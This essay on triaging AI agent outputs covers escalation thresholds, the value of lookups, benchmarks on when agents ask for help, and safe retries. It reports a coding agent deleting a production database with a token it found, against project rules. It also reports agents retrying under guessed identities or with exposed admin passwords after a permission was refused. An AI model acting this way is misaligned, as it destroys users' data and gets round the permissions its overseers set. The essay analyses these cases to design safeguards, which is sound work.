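CORTEX, the alert-triage system built by Wei and colleagues, treats insufficient evidence in the opposite way. It routes each alert to one or more of seven investigation procedures, each with written criteria for escalation. Two logins more than 500 miles apart, for instance, count as actionable if nobody could have travelled that far in the time between them. If no procedure escalates the alert, CORTEX files it as non-actionable, even if the reason is insufficient evidence.

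The other reasons are useful because they help identify what to fix. If a false alarm came from a flawed rule, the rule needs improving. If it came from bad data, the data feed needs repair. Suspicious but expected behaviour may need no fix. Insufficient evidence doesn't belong with these reasons, because the system has found no harmless explanation. Under the four questions, an alert with insufficient evidence needs more data, or a human if there is nothing left to search. A builder can copy the other noise subclasses and leave out insufficient evidence.

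Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from real security teams. Its F1 score for actionable alerts was 0.78, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. It scored lower on giving the right reason for a dismissal, at 0.69 against the single agent's 0.54. The median alert took 152 seconds, compared with 45 for the single agent. They also report that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9 to 14.2 percent, but they calculate it on alerts the system called non-actionable, so it may be closer to a rate of missed attacks. They don't report how many real attacks were labeled "insufficient evidence", which is the figure a builder would most want.

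### Naming what is missing

The second and third questions require the triage step to recognise what kind of thing is missing. Unlu used a test called SSTA-32 to check whether a language model can do this. The test has eight tasks, each with one complete version and three blocked versions that differ from it by a small edit.

In the revenue table task, for instance, the model should answer the original question, but if the word "net" is deleted, it should ask which figure the user wants. It should request access when asked to edit a spreadsheet it can't open, and abstain when asked about a missing quarter.

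Unlu ran the 32 requests with four prompts. The percentages below are for the 24 blocked requests:

| Prompt | Answered anyway | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant instructions | 41.7% | 45.8% |
| Four named responses to choose from | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| Four named responses and a confidence score | 0% | 58.3% |
| Four named responses and a checklist | 8.3% | 91.7% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the model asked for clarification on only one of the eight ambiguous requests. With a confidence score added, it stopped answering when it shouldn't, but tended to abstain whenever its confidence was low, even if one question or permission would have unblocked the task. Similarly, a score of 40 on the chairs invoice would be a reason not to pay, but wouldn't indicate whether the harness should query the warehouse or call a clerk.

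Unlu attributes the improvement to naming the categories, since the checklist added nothing. That seems plausible, but the prompt with the confidence score listed the same four responses and did much worse, so naming the categories is not always enough, and adding a number may do harm. The set of categories also has to be complete. When Unlu removed the option to abstain, along with the question about evidence, the share of blocked requests that the model answered anyway rose from 8.3 to 37.5 percent.

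The test was small, and because the correct labels were in the same session, 91.7 percent is an upper bound on what named categories can achieve. The requests also contained everything the model needed, from the start, to spot the problem. The benchmark HiL-Bench found that models are much worse at knowing when to ask if obstacles emerge only during the work.

Unlu's labels translate fairly easily into the four verdicts. If a request is complete, it is safe to proceed, while a request that is ambiguous or lacks access needs a human. A request for a figure that doesn't exist yet needs more data, but nobody can supply it, so the next step is to stop.

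### The model proposes and code decides

Recognising what is missing usually takes a language model, but a model shouldn't decide the next step on its own. A common compromise is to have the model propose a verdict and fixed code choose the step. At the invoice company, the model might propose "safe to proceed" and cite the order, the delivery record and the bank details. The code releases the payment only after confirming that those records exist and match, and that the amount is within the agent's limit. If the model proposes "noise" for a duplicate, the code can require the number of an invoice that the company has already paid.

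*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind for customer service at a financial platform. A model reads the conversation and chooses whether to answer, ask the customer to clarify, or suggest handing over to a person. It bases this choice on evidence in a fixed format, where each item has an identifier, a source and a list of permitted actions. Code controls what evidence the model can see, limits the number of clarifying questions, and decides whether to hand over based on the state of the conversation.

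After launch, reviewers judged 1,508 conversations with this system and 1,508 with the company's older one, which only retrieved help articles and wrote answers from them. They rated 89.52 percent of the new system's conversations correct, compared with 79.00 percent of the older system's. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points, not by random assignment, so some of the gap may come from differences in what they asked. The new system also had better search and more sources of evidence. The comparison therefore can't show how much the fixed code contributed.

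A more controlled test on 200 held-back conversations shows where some of the improvement came from. The starting version handled 86.5 percent correctly. Ranking the help articles better raised this to 88.5 percent, training the model that makes the final choice raised it to 90.5 percent when done alone, and doing both raised it to 92.5 percent. In an earlier diagnostic test, swapping that model for a different one changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Wu and colleagues did not test a version without the code's limits.

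Of the 117 corrected decisions in the training examples, 53 taught the model to ask a question when it had picked an unsuitable article, and 26 taught it to give an article when it had asked needlessly. For example, the untrained model answered "Unfreeze my withdrawal" with a generic request for clarification, although there was an article on withdrawal restrictions.

The main argument for this division of labour is that the limits hold even when the model is wrong. A builder can also test the code without running a model and change a payment limit in one place.

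Wu and colleagues identify reduced autonomy as the drawback. Fixed rules cover only the situations someone anticipated, and a customer with an unusual problem may hit a limit meant for ordinary ones. The code also can't catch a wrong verdict that breaks no rule. If the model calls a fraudulent invoice safe and the amount is below the limit, the code will pay it. Wu and colleagues hadn't yet comprehensively labelled whether the system clarified and handed over at the right times, so there is no good measure of its accuracy on the cases that most need a person. The compromise is clearly worthwhile for payments and deletions, but for low-stakes replies the lost flexibility may outweigh the benefit.

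### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 shows how a wrong verdict can turn a small obstacle into a serious loss. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their businesses. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers depended on. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

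The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In an unrelated file, it found an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to Railway. The token had been stored there for managing web domains, but the agent used it to send the deletion command. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume had the same name in staging and production, according to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

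The credential mismatch was the first output that needed a verdict. It blocked the task, so it wasn't noise. The agent could have looked up useful facts, such as whether production used the same volume and whether Railway could undo a deletion. Railway's API documentation already warned that the command permanently deletes the volume and its data, as a Railway employee told another customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). That would have left the question of what credentials the agent should have in staging. Only someone at PocketOS could answer that, so the right verdict was "needs a human", but the agent treated the mismatch as a fault to repair.

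The second output, the proposed deletion, fails the fourth question. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the project's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but the agent was right about what it should have done.

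People disagreed about whether the agent had permission. Information Age reported that some critics thought PocketOS had given it too much access, and that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token had the broadest scope available. Narrower scopes existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's system checked only that the token was valid. A triage step needs a separate record of what the agent may do, because a valid token shows only that the action is possible.

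Other agents besides PocketOS's have looked for a way around a refusal. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a task in which the agent's account lacked the right to delete a log. In 127 of 288 trials, the agent tried again under a guessed identity. Elsewhere in the experiments, a tool result exposed an administrator's password in 106 trials, and the agent used it in 24 of them. A refused permission should therefore count as strong evidence for "needs a human", and the harness should hold any later attempt to do the same thing with different credentials.

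Blocking commands by name would be too crude. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents twice deleted tables from production databases during legitimate debugging. Both were temporary tables that the developers had recently made and meant to rebuild, so no harm was done. The same command could have been disastrous on another table, so the triage step also has to check who created the table, what it contains and whether the task calls for removing it. If it can't establish those facts, it should hold the deletion for a person to review. The team had switched off approval for individual commands because the interruptions slowed them down, which is a good reason to require approval only for destructive actions.

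PocketOS had a rule against destructive commands, but it was in the agent's instructions, which Crane calls "advisory, not enforcing". Code in the harness could have held the command before it ran. Such code is hard to write reliably because an agent with access to a command line can word the same request in many ways, so the provider needs a safeguard too. At the time, a volume deleted from Railway's dashboard could be restored within 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

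## Weighing action, more data and a human decision

Most outputs are less clear-cut than a deletion that the project's rules forbid. For example, an invoice can pass every available check and still have a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Whether to send it to a clerk at triage depends mostly on the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake.

### The escalation threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *R* the cost of a review and *E* the cost of acting on a wrong output. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and *E* if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*E*. Escalating costs *R* every time, assuming the reviewer always gets the answer right. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

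*R* < (1 − *p*)*E*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *R*/*E*.

The escalation threshold is 1 − *R*/*E*. At the invoice company, a review costs 8 dollars and a wrong payment costs 200, so the threshold is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. A payment that is 95 percent likely to be right should go to a clerk, because a 5 percent chance of losing 200 dollars costs 10 dollars on average, and a review costs only 8.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise characters, and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best system. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the optimum rule for rejecting a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the threshold as 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for a rejection if the penalty for an error is 1. When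 *c* is 0.2, any probability above 0.8 is enough to act, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A triage step therefore only needs to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the rule to language model agents. It proves that 1 − *R*/*E* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match observed frequencies.

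### The invoices at the threshold

The company's 1,000 daily invoices fall into three groups, and the cheaper choice differs between them:

| Invoices | Cost of paying them all | Cost of reviewing them all | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 at 0.99 | $1,400 | $5,600 | Pay |
| 200 at 0.95 | $2,000 | $1,600 | Review |
| 100 at 0.70 | $6,000 | $800 | Review |
| All 1,000 | $9,400 | $8,000 | $3,800 with the threshold |

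Most of the savings come from the two outer groups. The 200 invoices at 0.95 are so close to the threshold that the wrong choice costs only $400 a day.

If the agent overstates its confidence by 0.03, the middle group appears to be at 0.98, the harness pays those invoices without review, and the daily cost rises to 4,200 dollars. A mistake of this size is easy to make, because an estimate of 0.95 based on an audit of 200 invoices would have a margin of error of about 0.03 in either direction.

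Understating confidence can be much more expensive. If the agent's estimates are 0.04 too low, it rates the 700 good invoices at 0.95, every invoice goes to a clerk, and the cost is 8,000 dollars. If the estimates are 0.26 too high, no invoices go to a clerk. Kaddour and colleagues found larger overestimates than that in coding agents, so a threshold applied to such estimates would have practically no effect.

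*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The company could likewise raise the threshold for new suppliers if audits show that the agent is overconfident about them. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves a bound on the extra loss from miscalibration and concludes that improving the probabilities helps a builder more than refining the decision rule. He studies a small model that hands over to a stronger one, which can also be wrong. If the stronger model is right with probability *q*, the final threshold falls to *q* − *R*/*E*, and the same adjustment applies to a fallible human reviewer.

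### What more data is worth

Instead of paying or asking a clerk, the agent can often look something up first. Suppose a 0.50-dollar lookup in the delivery records splits the 100 doubtful invoices into 60 that are right with probability 0.99 and 40 that are right with probability 0.265. (The average is still 0.70.) The company pays the 60 and sends the 40 to a clerk:

- 100 lookups cost 50 dollars.
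- Errors among the 60 paid invoices cost 60 × 0.01 × 200 = 120 dollars.
- 40 reviews cost 320 dollars.

The total is 490 dollars, compared with 800 for reviewing all 100.

The same lookup could be useless for the 700 invoices at 0.99. If it split them into 350 at 0.995 and 350 at 0.985, the agent would have more information, but both halves would still be above 0.96. The harness would pay all 700 anyway, so the company would have spent 350 dollars on lookups that changed no decisions.

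Fetching more data is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision and the expected saving is greater than the cost of fetching it. Decision theorists call the expected saving the value of information. For a single case, the cost of the best available choice is the smaller of *R* and (1 − *p*)*E*. The value of a lookup is that cost before the lookup minus the average cost afterwards, taken over the possible results. For a doubtful invoice, the cost is 8 dollars before the lookup and averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.40 dollars afterwards, so the company should buy the lookup at any price below 3.60 dollars.

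A builder can also work out the most that any lookup could be worth by assuming it always reveals whether the payment is right. In the 0.95 group, such a lookup would replace an 8-dollar review with a 5 percent chance of needing one, which saves 7.60 dollars on average. It would save 5.60 dollars in the 0.70 group and 1.92 dollars in the 0.99 group. The saving peaks at 7.68 dollars, exactly at the threshold, where the choice between paying and reviewing is closest, so no lookup that costs more than that is worth making.

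Asking the user a question works the same way, except that it takes the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model list what the user might want, assign a probability to each possibility, and estimate how each answer to a question would change those probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for the user's time, and acts once no question is worth asking.

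The alternatives were to ask a fixed number of questions or to keep asking until the model's stated confidence reached a set level. On tasks that included guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness and choosing a flight, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One reason is that a fixed confidence level doesn't account for the stakes, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. But the model supplied every probability in the calculation, so poor calibration would also distort the estimates of which questions are worth asking.

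The value of a lookup is hard to measure from real use. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, notes that a single run shows what happened with the tool call or without it, but not both. To get round this, the company could make the lookup on a random sample of invoices and record how often it would have changed the decision. A benchmark can avoid the problem. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gives agents planning problems in which only a person knows some of the facts, and uses a solver to compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. It also includes facts that leave the plan unchanged, to catch agents that ask about everything.

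When several lookups are possible, evaluating them one at a time can mislead. A delivery record might change nothing on its own but settle the case when combined with a signed receipt. Shaikh treats this as an optimal stopping problem. At each step, the agent compares the expected loss from escalating now with the loss from taking one more step plus the expected loss from choosing well afterwards. He proves that if each new piece of evidence is independent given the right answer, the best policy is still a threshold, though the threshold changes as the work goes on. For most triage steps, with two or three quick lookups available, trying the likely combinations on past cases is probably enough.

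### The thresholds models use on their own

Many agents have no explicit threshold, and the model decides whether to go ahead. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured what threshold eight models apply in practice, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). The tasks used records of human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

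Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint from a simple statistical model, then made a prediction. A hint might be that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a person. By comparing cases with more and less accurate hints, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they treat as the model's implicit threshold.

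The thresholds ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100 percent means the fitted line never drops to one half, so the model would escalate most cases even with a perfect hint. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91 percent, 38 points above that of the larger GPT-5-mini.

None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts in this part of the experiment didn't mention costs. But a company that lets the model decide also lets it set the cost ratio. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could greatly reduce escalations without anyone changing a setting.

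The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 percent). Average self-estimates ranged from 76 to 97 percent, while average accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent. The inference is valid only if removing the hints changes a model's confidence and nothing else.

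Good average calibration can hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80 percent, close to the actual 78, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A builder should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of case the agent handles.

Stating the costs can help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 0.75, and counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

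| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both. With reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, which cancelled the benefit. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even the best combination got about one decision in eight wrong, although the calculation takes only one line of code.

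After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B made the choice with the lower expected cost essentially every time, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film task, which was left out of the training. The training examples were worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1.

Without the hint, its score fell to about 84 percent. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but used an invented accuracy, typically between 75 and 85 percent. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time. It had learned the formula in training but not how to estimate *p*, which is the hard part. A builder would do better to put the formula in code and focus on measuring how often the agent is right for each combination of check results.

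### Noticing that there is something to ask

A threshold only helps if the agent notices that it has a decision to make, and in a long task that decision may arise only halfway through. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), at the data company Scale AI, tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 tasks, half of them programming and half writing database queries. In each task they hid three to five pieces of necessary information, which they called blockers.

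Some requests lacked information, such as one for the number of "quick pit stops" that didn't define quick. Others were ambiguous, for example about which countries count as the Middle East. Others contradicted themselves, such as one for statistics on northern California schools that named southern ones.

The agent could use a tool to ask another language model for help. That model returned the missing fact if the question targeted a specific blocker, and "irrelevant question" if it didn't. Most blockers became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 percent of the blockers in the database tasks when it could read the tasks but not open the databases, and 61 percent when it had full access.

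Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker, recall is the share of blockers that it resolves by asking, and

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has 80 percent recall but only 8 percent precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5 percent. The formula therefore penalises asking too many questions as well as asking too few.

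The main comparison gave agents either all the information from the start or the tool for asking. These are the shares of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
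| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The fall is so steep partly because a task fails if even one blocker remains. The query tasks had about four blockers each, and Claude resolved 61 percent of them. If it resolved each blocker independently at that rate, it would resolve all four in 14 percent of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36 percent of the time, close to the 39 percent it achieved. Recall, the share of blockers resolved, is therefore a better guide than the task success rate to how often an agent misses something.

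The GPT models mostly failed by asking too few questions. They averaged between one and two per task and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude asked more but sometimes ignored what it had found. In 8 of the 20 query failures that the researchers classed as pursuing the wrong goal, Claude submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that it was wrong. A harness might catch some of these cases, because the evidence is already in the agent's output.

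HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice gaps more than whether they can judge if a question is worth asking. Every blocker prevents a correct answer, so asking about it is always worthwhile, and the only possible penalty for a question is a lower precision score. The simulated colleague is also stricter than most real ones, who would probably answer a broad question or point out something the agent had overlooked.

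Training can make a model better at asking questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of blockers found. Even without the final reward, asking a new question has a positive expected reward whenever it has more than a 25 percent chance of being relevant. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose on tasks outside the training set. Training on database queries also improved the questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. Each test set had only 30 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but transfer in both directions suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask.

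Instructions can also make a large difference, though they don't carry over well between agents. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding harnesses. Telling OpenAI's Codex that it would fail the task if it didn't ask raised its success rate from 7 to 53 percent and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Similar wording had much less effect on Claude Code, which responded better when the instructions stopped it from inferring answers from existing code. Its best success rate was 15 percent, up from 3. An instruction this forceful suits tasks that always contain a blocker, but on ordinary work it could produce many pointless questions.

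Newer models score much higher. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, solving 27.67 percent of tasks. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. The October list doesn't label the measure, but if it is still the share of tasks solved, the leading model's score is close to what earlier models achieved with full information. The list gives no Ask-F1 scores, so the improvement could come from better questions or just from more questions. Developers may also have trained on the tasks, two thirds of which are public, or on similar ones.

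### When the costs are uncertain

The threshold formula requires the cost of a review and the cost of an error, and companies rarely know both. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises this objection to cost-based rules generally and proposes limiting the share of cases that the system rejects instead. Similarly, a company might decide that its clerks can handle 300 invoices a day and send them the 300 most doubtful. This is practical, but it still implies a cost for errors. Reviewing the invoices at 0.95 makes sense only if a wrong payment costs more than 160 dollars, since 8/0.05 = 160.

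Calculating such break-even points is often easier than estimating the cost of an error. The invoices at 0.70 need a review if a wrong payment costs more than about 27 dollars, and those at 0.99 only if it costs more than 800. The best policy is the same for any error cost between 160 and 800 dollars, so an estimate of "a few hundred" from the finance department is precise enough.

The cost of an error also varies from case to case. The threshold is 0.9996 when a wrong payment would lose the company 20,000 dollars for good, and 0.60 when the bank can reverse the payment for 20 dollars' worth of work. A single threshold for all invoices would send too many small ones to clerks and too few large ones. If clerks can't review everything that falls below the threshold, they should start with the cases where a review saves the most, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. An invoice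 for 20,000 dollars with a 2 percent chance of error has an expected loss of 400 dollars, compared with 60 dollars for an ordinary doubtful invoice.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that priority should depend on whether a reviewer can fix the problem. In its test, ranking by review value nearly tied with ranking by risk on one measure when reviewers could see 20 percent of outputs. Ranking by review value did better on another measure, but that result relies on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

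The review cost can change too. It includes the delay as well as the clerk's wages, so a payment due today may cost more to hold than one due next month. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations pile up, so the best threshold depends on how many cases the system has already escalated.

### Errors that arrive together

The threshold applies to each invoice separately, but one fault can affect hundreds of them. Suppose the 700 good invoices all pass through the same scanning software, which works perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and misreads every invoice on the other day. Each invoice is still right with probability 0.99, and errors still cost 1,400 dollars a day on average. But the company now loses nothing on 99 days and 140,000 dollars on the other, a loss that a small company might not survive.

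The per-invoice rule is also wrong here. Under it, the company would never review an invoice at 0.99, because a review costs 8 dollars and saves 2 on average. But reviewing one invoice each morning would show whether the scanner was working. If the company reviewed the other 699 only when the first was wrong, its average cost would be about 64 dollars a day instead of 1,400. Real faults usually lie between this case and fully independent errors. A builder should therefore send a few random cases above the threshold for review, and hold the whole batch if the reviews find too many errors.

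Shared errors can also make the estimated probability wrong, especially when a system treats agreement between models as confirmation. Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988, well above the company's threshold. If they always made the same mistakes, an agreed answer would be right only 90 percent of the time and should go to a clerk.

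The evidence suggests that models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer, so upgrading every model in the panel may not make their votes more independent.

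### Decisions that always go to a person

For some actions, the threshold is so high that no realistic amount of evidence could show that the agent meets it. If a wrong deletion would cost $1 million and a review costs $8, the agent may act alone only if it is wrong less than 8 times in a million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 375,000 comparable deletions without an error. The invoice threshold requires an error rate below 4 percent, which about 75 error-free cases are enough to show at the same confidence. A builder with a record of 75 correct deletions should therefore send the next one to a person, whatever probability the agent reports.

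The figure of 0.99 describes ordinary invoices, but a criminal impersonating a supplier copies the order number, amount and layout so that the invoice will pass the checks. The agent's past accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect fraud. If a clerk must confirm every new bank account, a criminal can't avoid that check by submitting an invoice that scores above the threshold. If ten invoices a day have new account details, the rule costs 80 dollars a day.

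A high probability of being right also doesn't give the agent authority to act. The agent at PocketOS would have had no right to delete the volume even if it had correctly identified the volume as a test copy. Companies reserve some decisions for a named person so that someone is accountable for them.

Finally, some questions have no correct answer, so a model can't estimate the probability of being right. If the company can pay only one of two struggling suppliers this week, past data might predict which one the finance director would choose, but not which one deserves the money. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested similar questions in a side test, using dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. With a hint, the six models escalated between 68 and 98 percent of these cases, and the hint made little difference. That is mostly the right behaviour, but Qwen3.5-9B, which had the lowest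 rate, chose whom to save in nearly a third of cases. Code should hold the list of decisions reserved for people, because you can't rely on a model to recognise them every time.

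## Retrying a failed step and knowing when to stop

A clerk's review costs 8 dollars, so trying a failed step again is often cheaper than escalating it. But "retry" can mean four different things in an agent system, and each suits different faults:

| Kind of retry | Suits | Doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical call at once | A dropped connection, or one overloaded machine among many | A service that is overloaded as a whole |
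| Repeat the call after a wait | A locked database, a rate limit, a short outage | A missing file, a refused permission |
| Try another route | A missing or damaged record, a long outage | A refusal that covers the task itself |
| Ask the model to answer again | A badly formed request, the wrong tool, an answer that failed a check | Anything that is wrong outside the model |

Google's *Handling Overload* recommends retrying immediately when only a few of a service's many machines are overloaded, because the second call will probably reach a healthy one. If most are overloaded, the client shouldn't retry at all.

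Waiting before a retry gives the service time to recover. The usual method is exponential backoff, where the wait grows by a constant factor after each attempt, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends adding a random amount, called jitter, to each wait. Without it, 200 invoices that failed at the same moment would all be retried together and overload the database again.

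Another route means getting the same fact from a different source, such as a copy of the order in the supplier's file. If the agent is denied access to one source, it may use another that it already has access to, but it shouldn't look for another way into the first.

Asking the model again suits mistakes the model made itself, and works better if the new prompt adds information. For example, under the recovery policies in triage's *Policies & Recovery Actions*, a wrong tool call leads to a retry with a reminder of the available tools, and to escalation after three attempts. Retrying until an answer passes a check is risky. If a check catches 90 percent of wrong answers, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of five independent wrong answers will pass.

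The error message usually shows which of the four to use. Web services separate client errors, where the request itself is at fault, from server errors, which may pass. Some client errors may pass too. "Too many requests" is formally a client error, but sample code from AWS retries it. A purchase order created a second ago may also be "not found" until the new record reaches every copy of the database, so repeating the request once after a short wait can be worthwhile.

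### Payments that could go out twice

If the agent pays the 5,000 owed for the forty office chairs and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives, repeating the call would pay the supplier twice.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Reading a purchase order and setting an invoice's status to "paid" are idempotent, but sending money usually isn't. The Amazon Builders' Library treats calls with side effects as unsafe to retry unless the service makes them idempotent. A service can do this with a token. For a payment, the harness attaches the same token to every attempt, and when the bank receives a token it has already processed, it returns the original result without sending the money again.

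The token only works if it identifies the payment and stays the same for every attempt, so the harness should derive it from the invoice and save it before the first call. The harness shouldn't leave the token to the model, which might generate a new one when it plans the payment again.

The token may not prevent a duplicate payment if the agent retries by another route. If the bank transfer times out and the agent pays by card instead, the card company has never seen the token sent to the bank. The business paying the invoice therefore needs its own record that a payment is in progress, and the harness has to check that record before paying by any route.

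If the bank doesn't accept tokens, the harness has to check the account for the transfer. A transfer can take a while to appear, so its absence shortly after the timeout is weak evidence that the payment failed. If it's still unclear after the bank's normal processing time whether the payment went through, a clerk should find out.

### When another retry stops paying

Each failed retry is evidence that the fault is permanent. Suppose 80 out of 100 faults are temporary, and a retry clears a temporary fault half the time. The first retry clears 40 of the 100 faults. Of the 60 that remain, 40 are temporary, so the second retry clears 20 of the 60, or 33 percent. The third clears 10 of the remaining 40, or 25 percent.

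If a retry costs 1 dollar and a success saves an 8-dollar review, another retry is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 1/8, or 12.5 percent:

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the fault is passing | Chance that the next retry works | Expected gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | $2.20 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | $1.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | $1.00 |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | $0.33 |
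| 4 | 20% | 10% | −$0.20 |

The harness should therefore stop after four retries. It only needs to look one step ahead because the chance of success falls with each retry, so a later retry can't make up for one that loses money.

In general, if a share *t* of faults is passing and a retry clears a passing fault with probability *s*, then after *k* failed retries the next one works with probability

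*ts*(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup> / (*t*(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup> + 1 − *t*).

The harness should stop when this falls below the cost of a retry divided by the saving from a success.

The exact limit has a fairly small effect on savings. Compared with escalating at once, a limit of four retries saves 3.70 dollars per fault on average, a limit of three saves 3.60 and a limit of two saves 3.20. Inputs such as the cost of a retry matter more. The best limit rises to eight if a retry costs 10 cents and falls to one if it costs 3 dollars.

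Identifying the type of fault helps more than tuning the retry limit. After a refused permission, *t* is close to zero, so even one retry is a waste. If a fault were certain to be temporary, each retry's chance of success would stay at 50 percent and the formula would never give a stopping point, so the harness would need a deadline. The calculation also holds only if the attempts are far enough apart to be independent. During a ten-minute outage, four retries within ten seconds are practically one attempt.

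### Faults that many tasks share

A retry limit for each invoice doesn't protect a service that all the invoices use. If the order database goes down and the harness retries all 1,000 invoices four times, it sends 4,000 extra calls to a database that is already failing.

Even a small overload can grow this way. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later on top of the next 10,100. It then rejects 200, then 300, and may eventually crash and push its work onto other machines.

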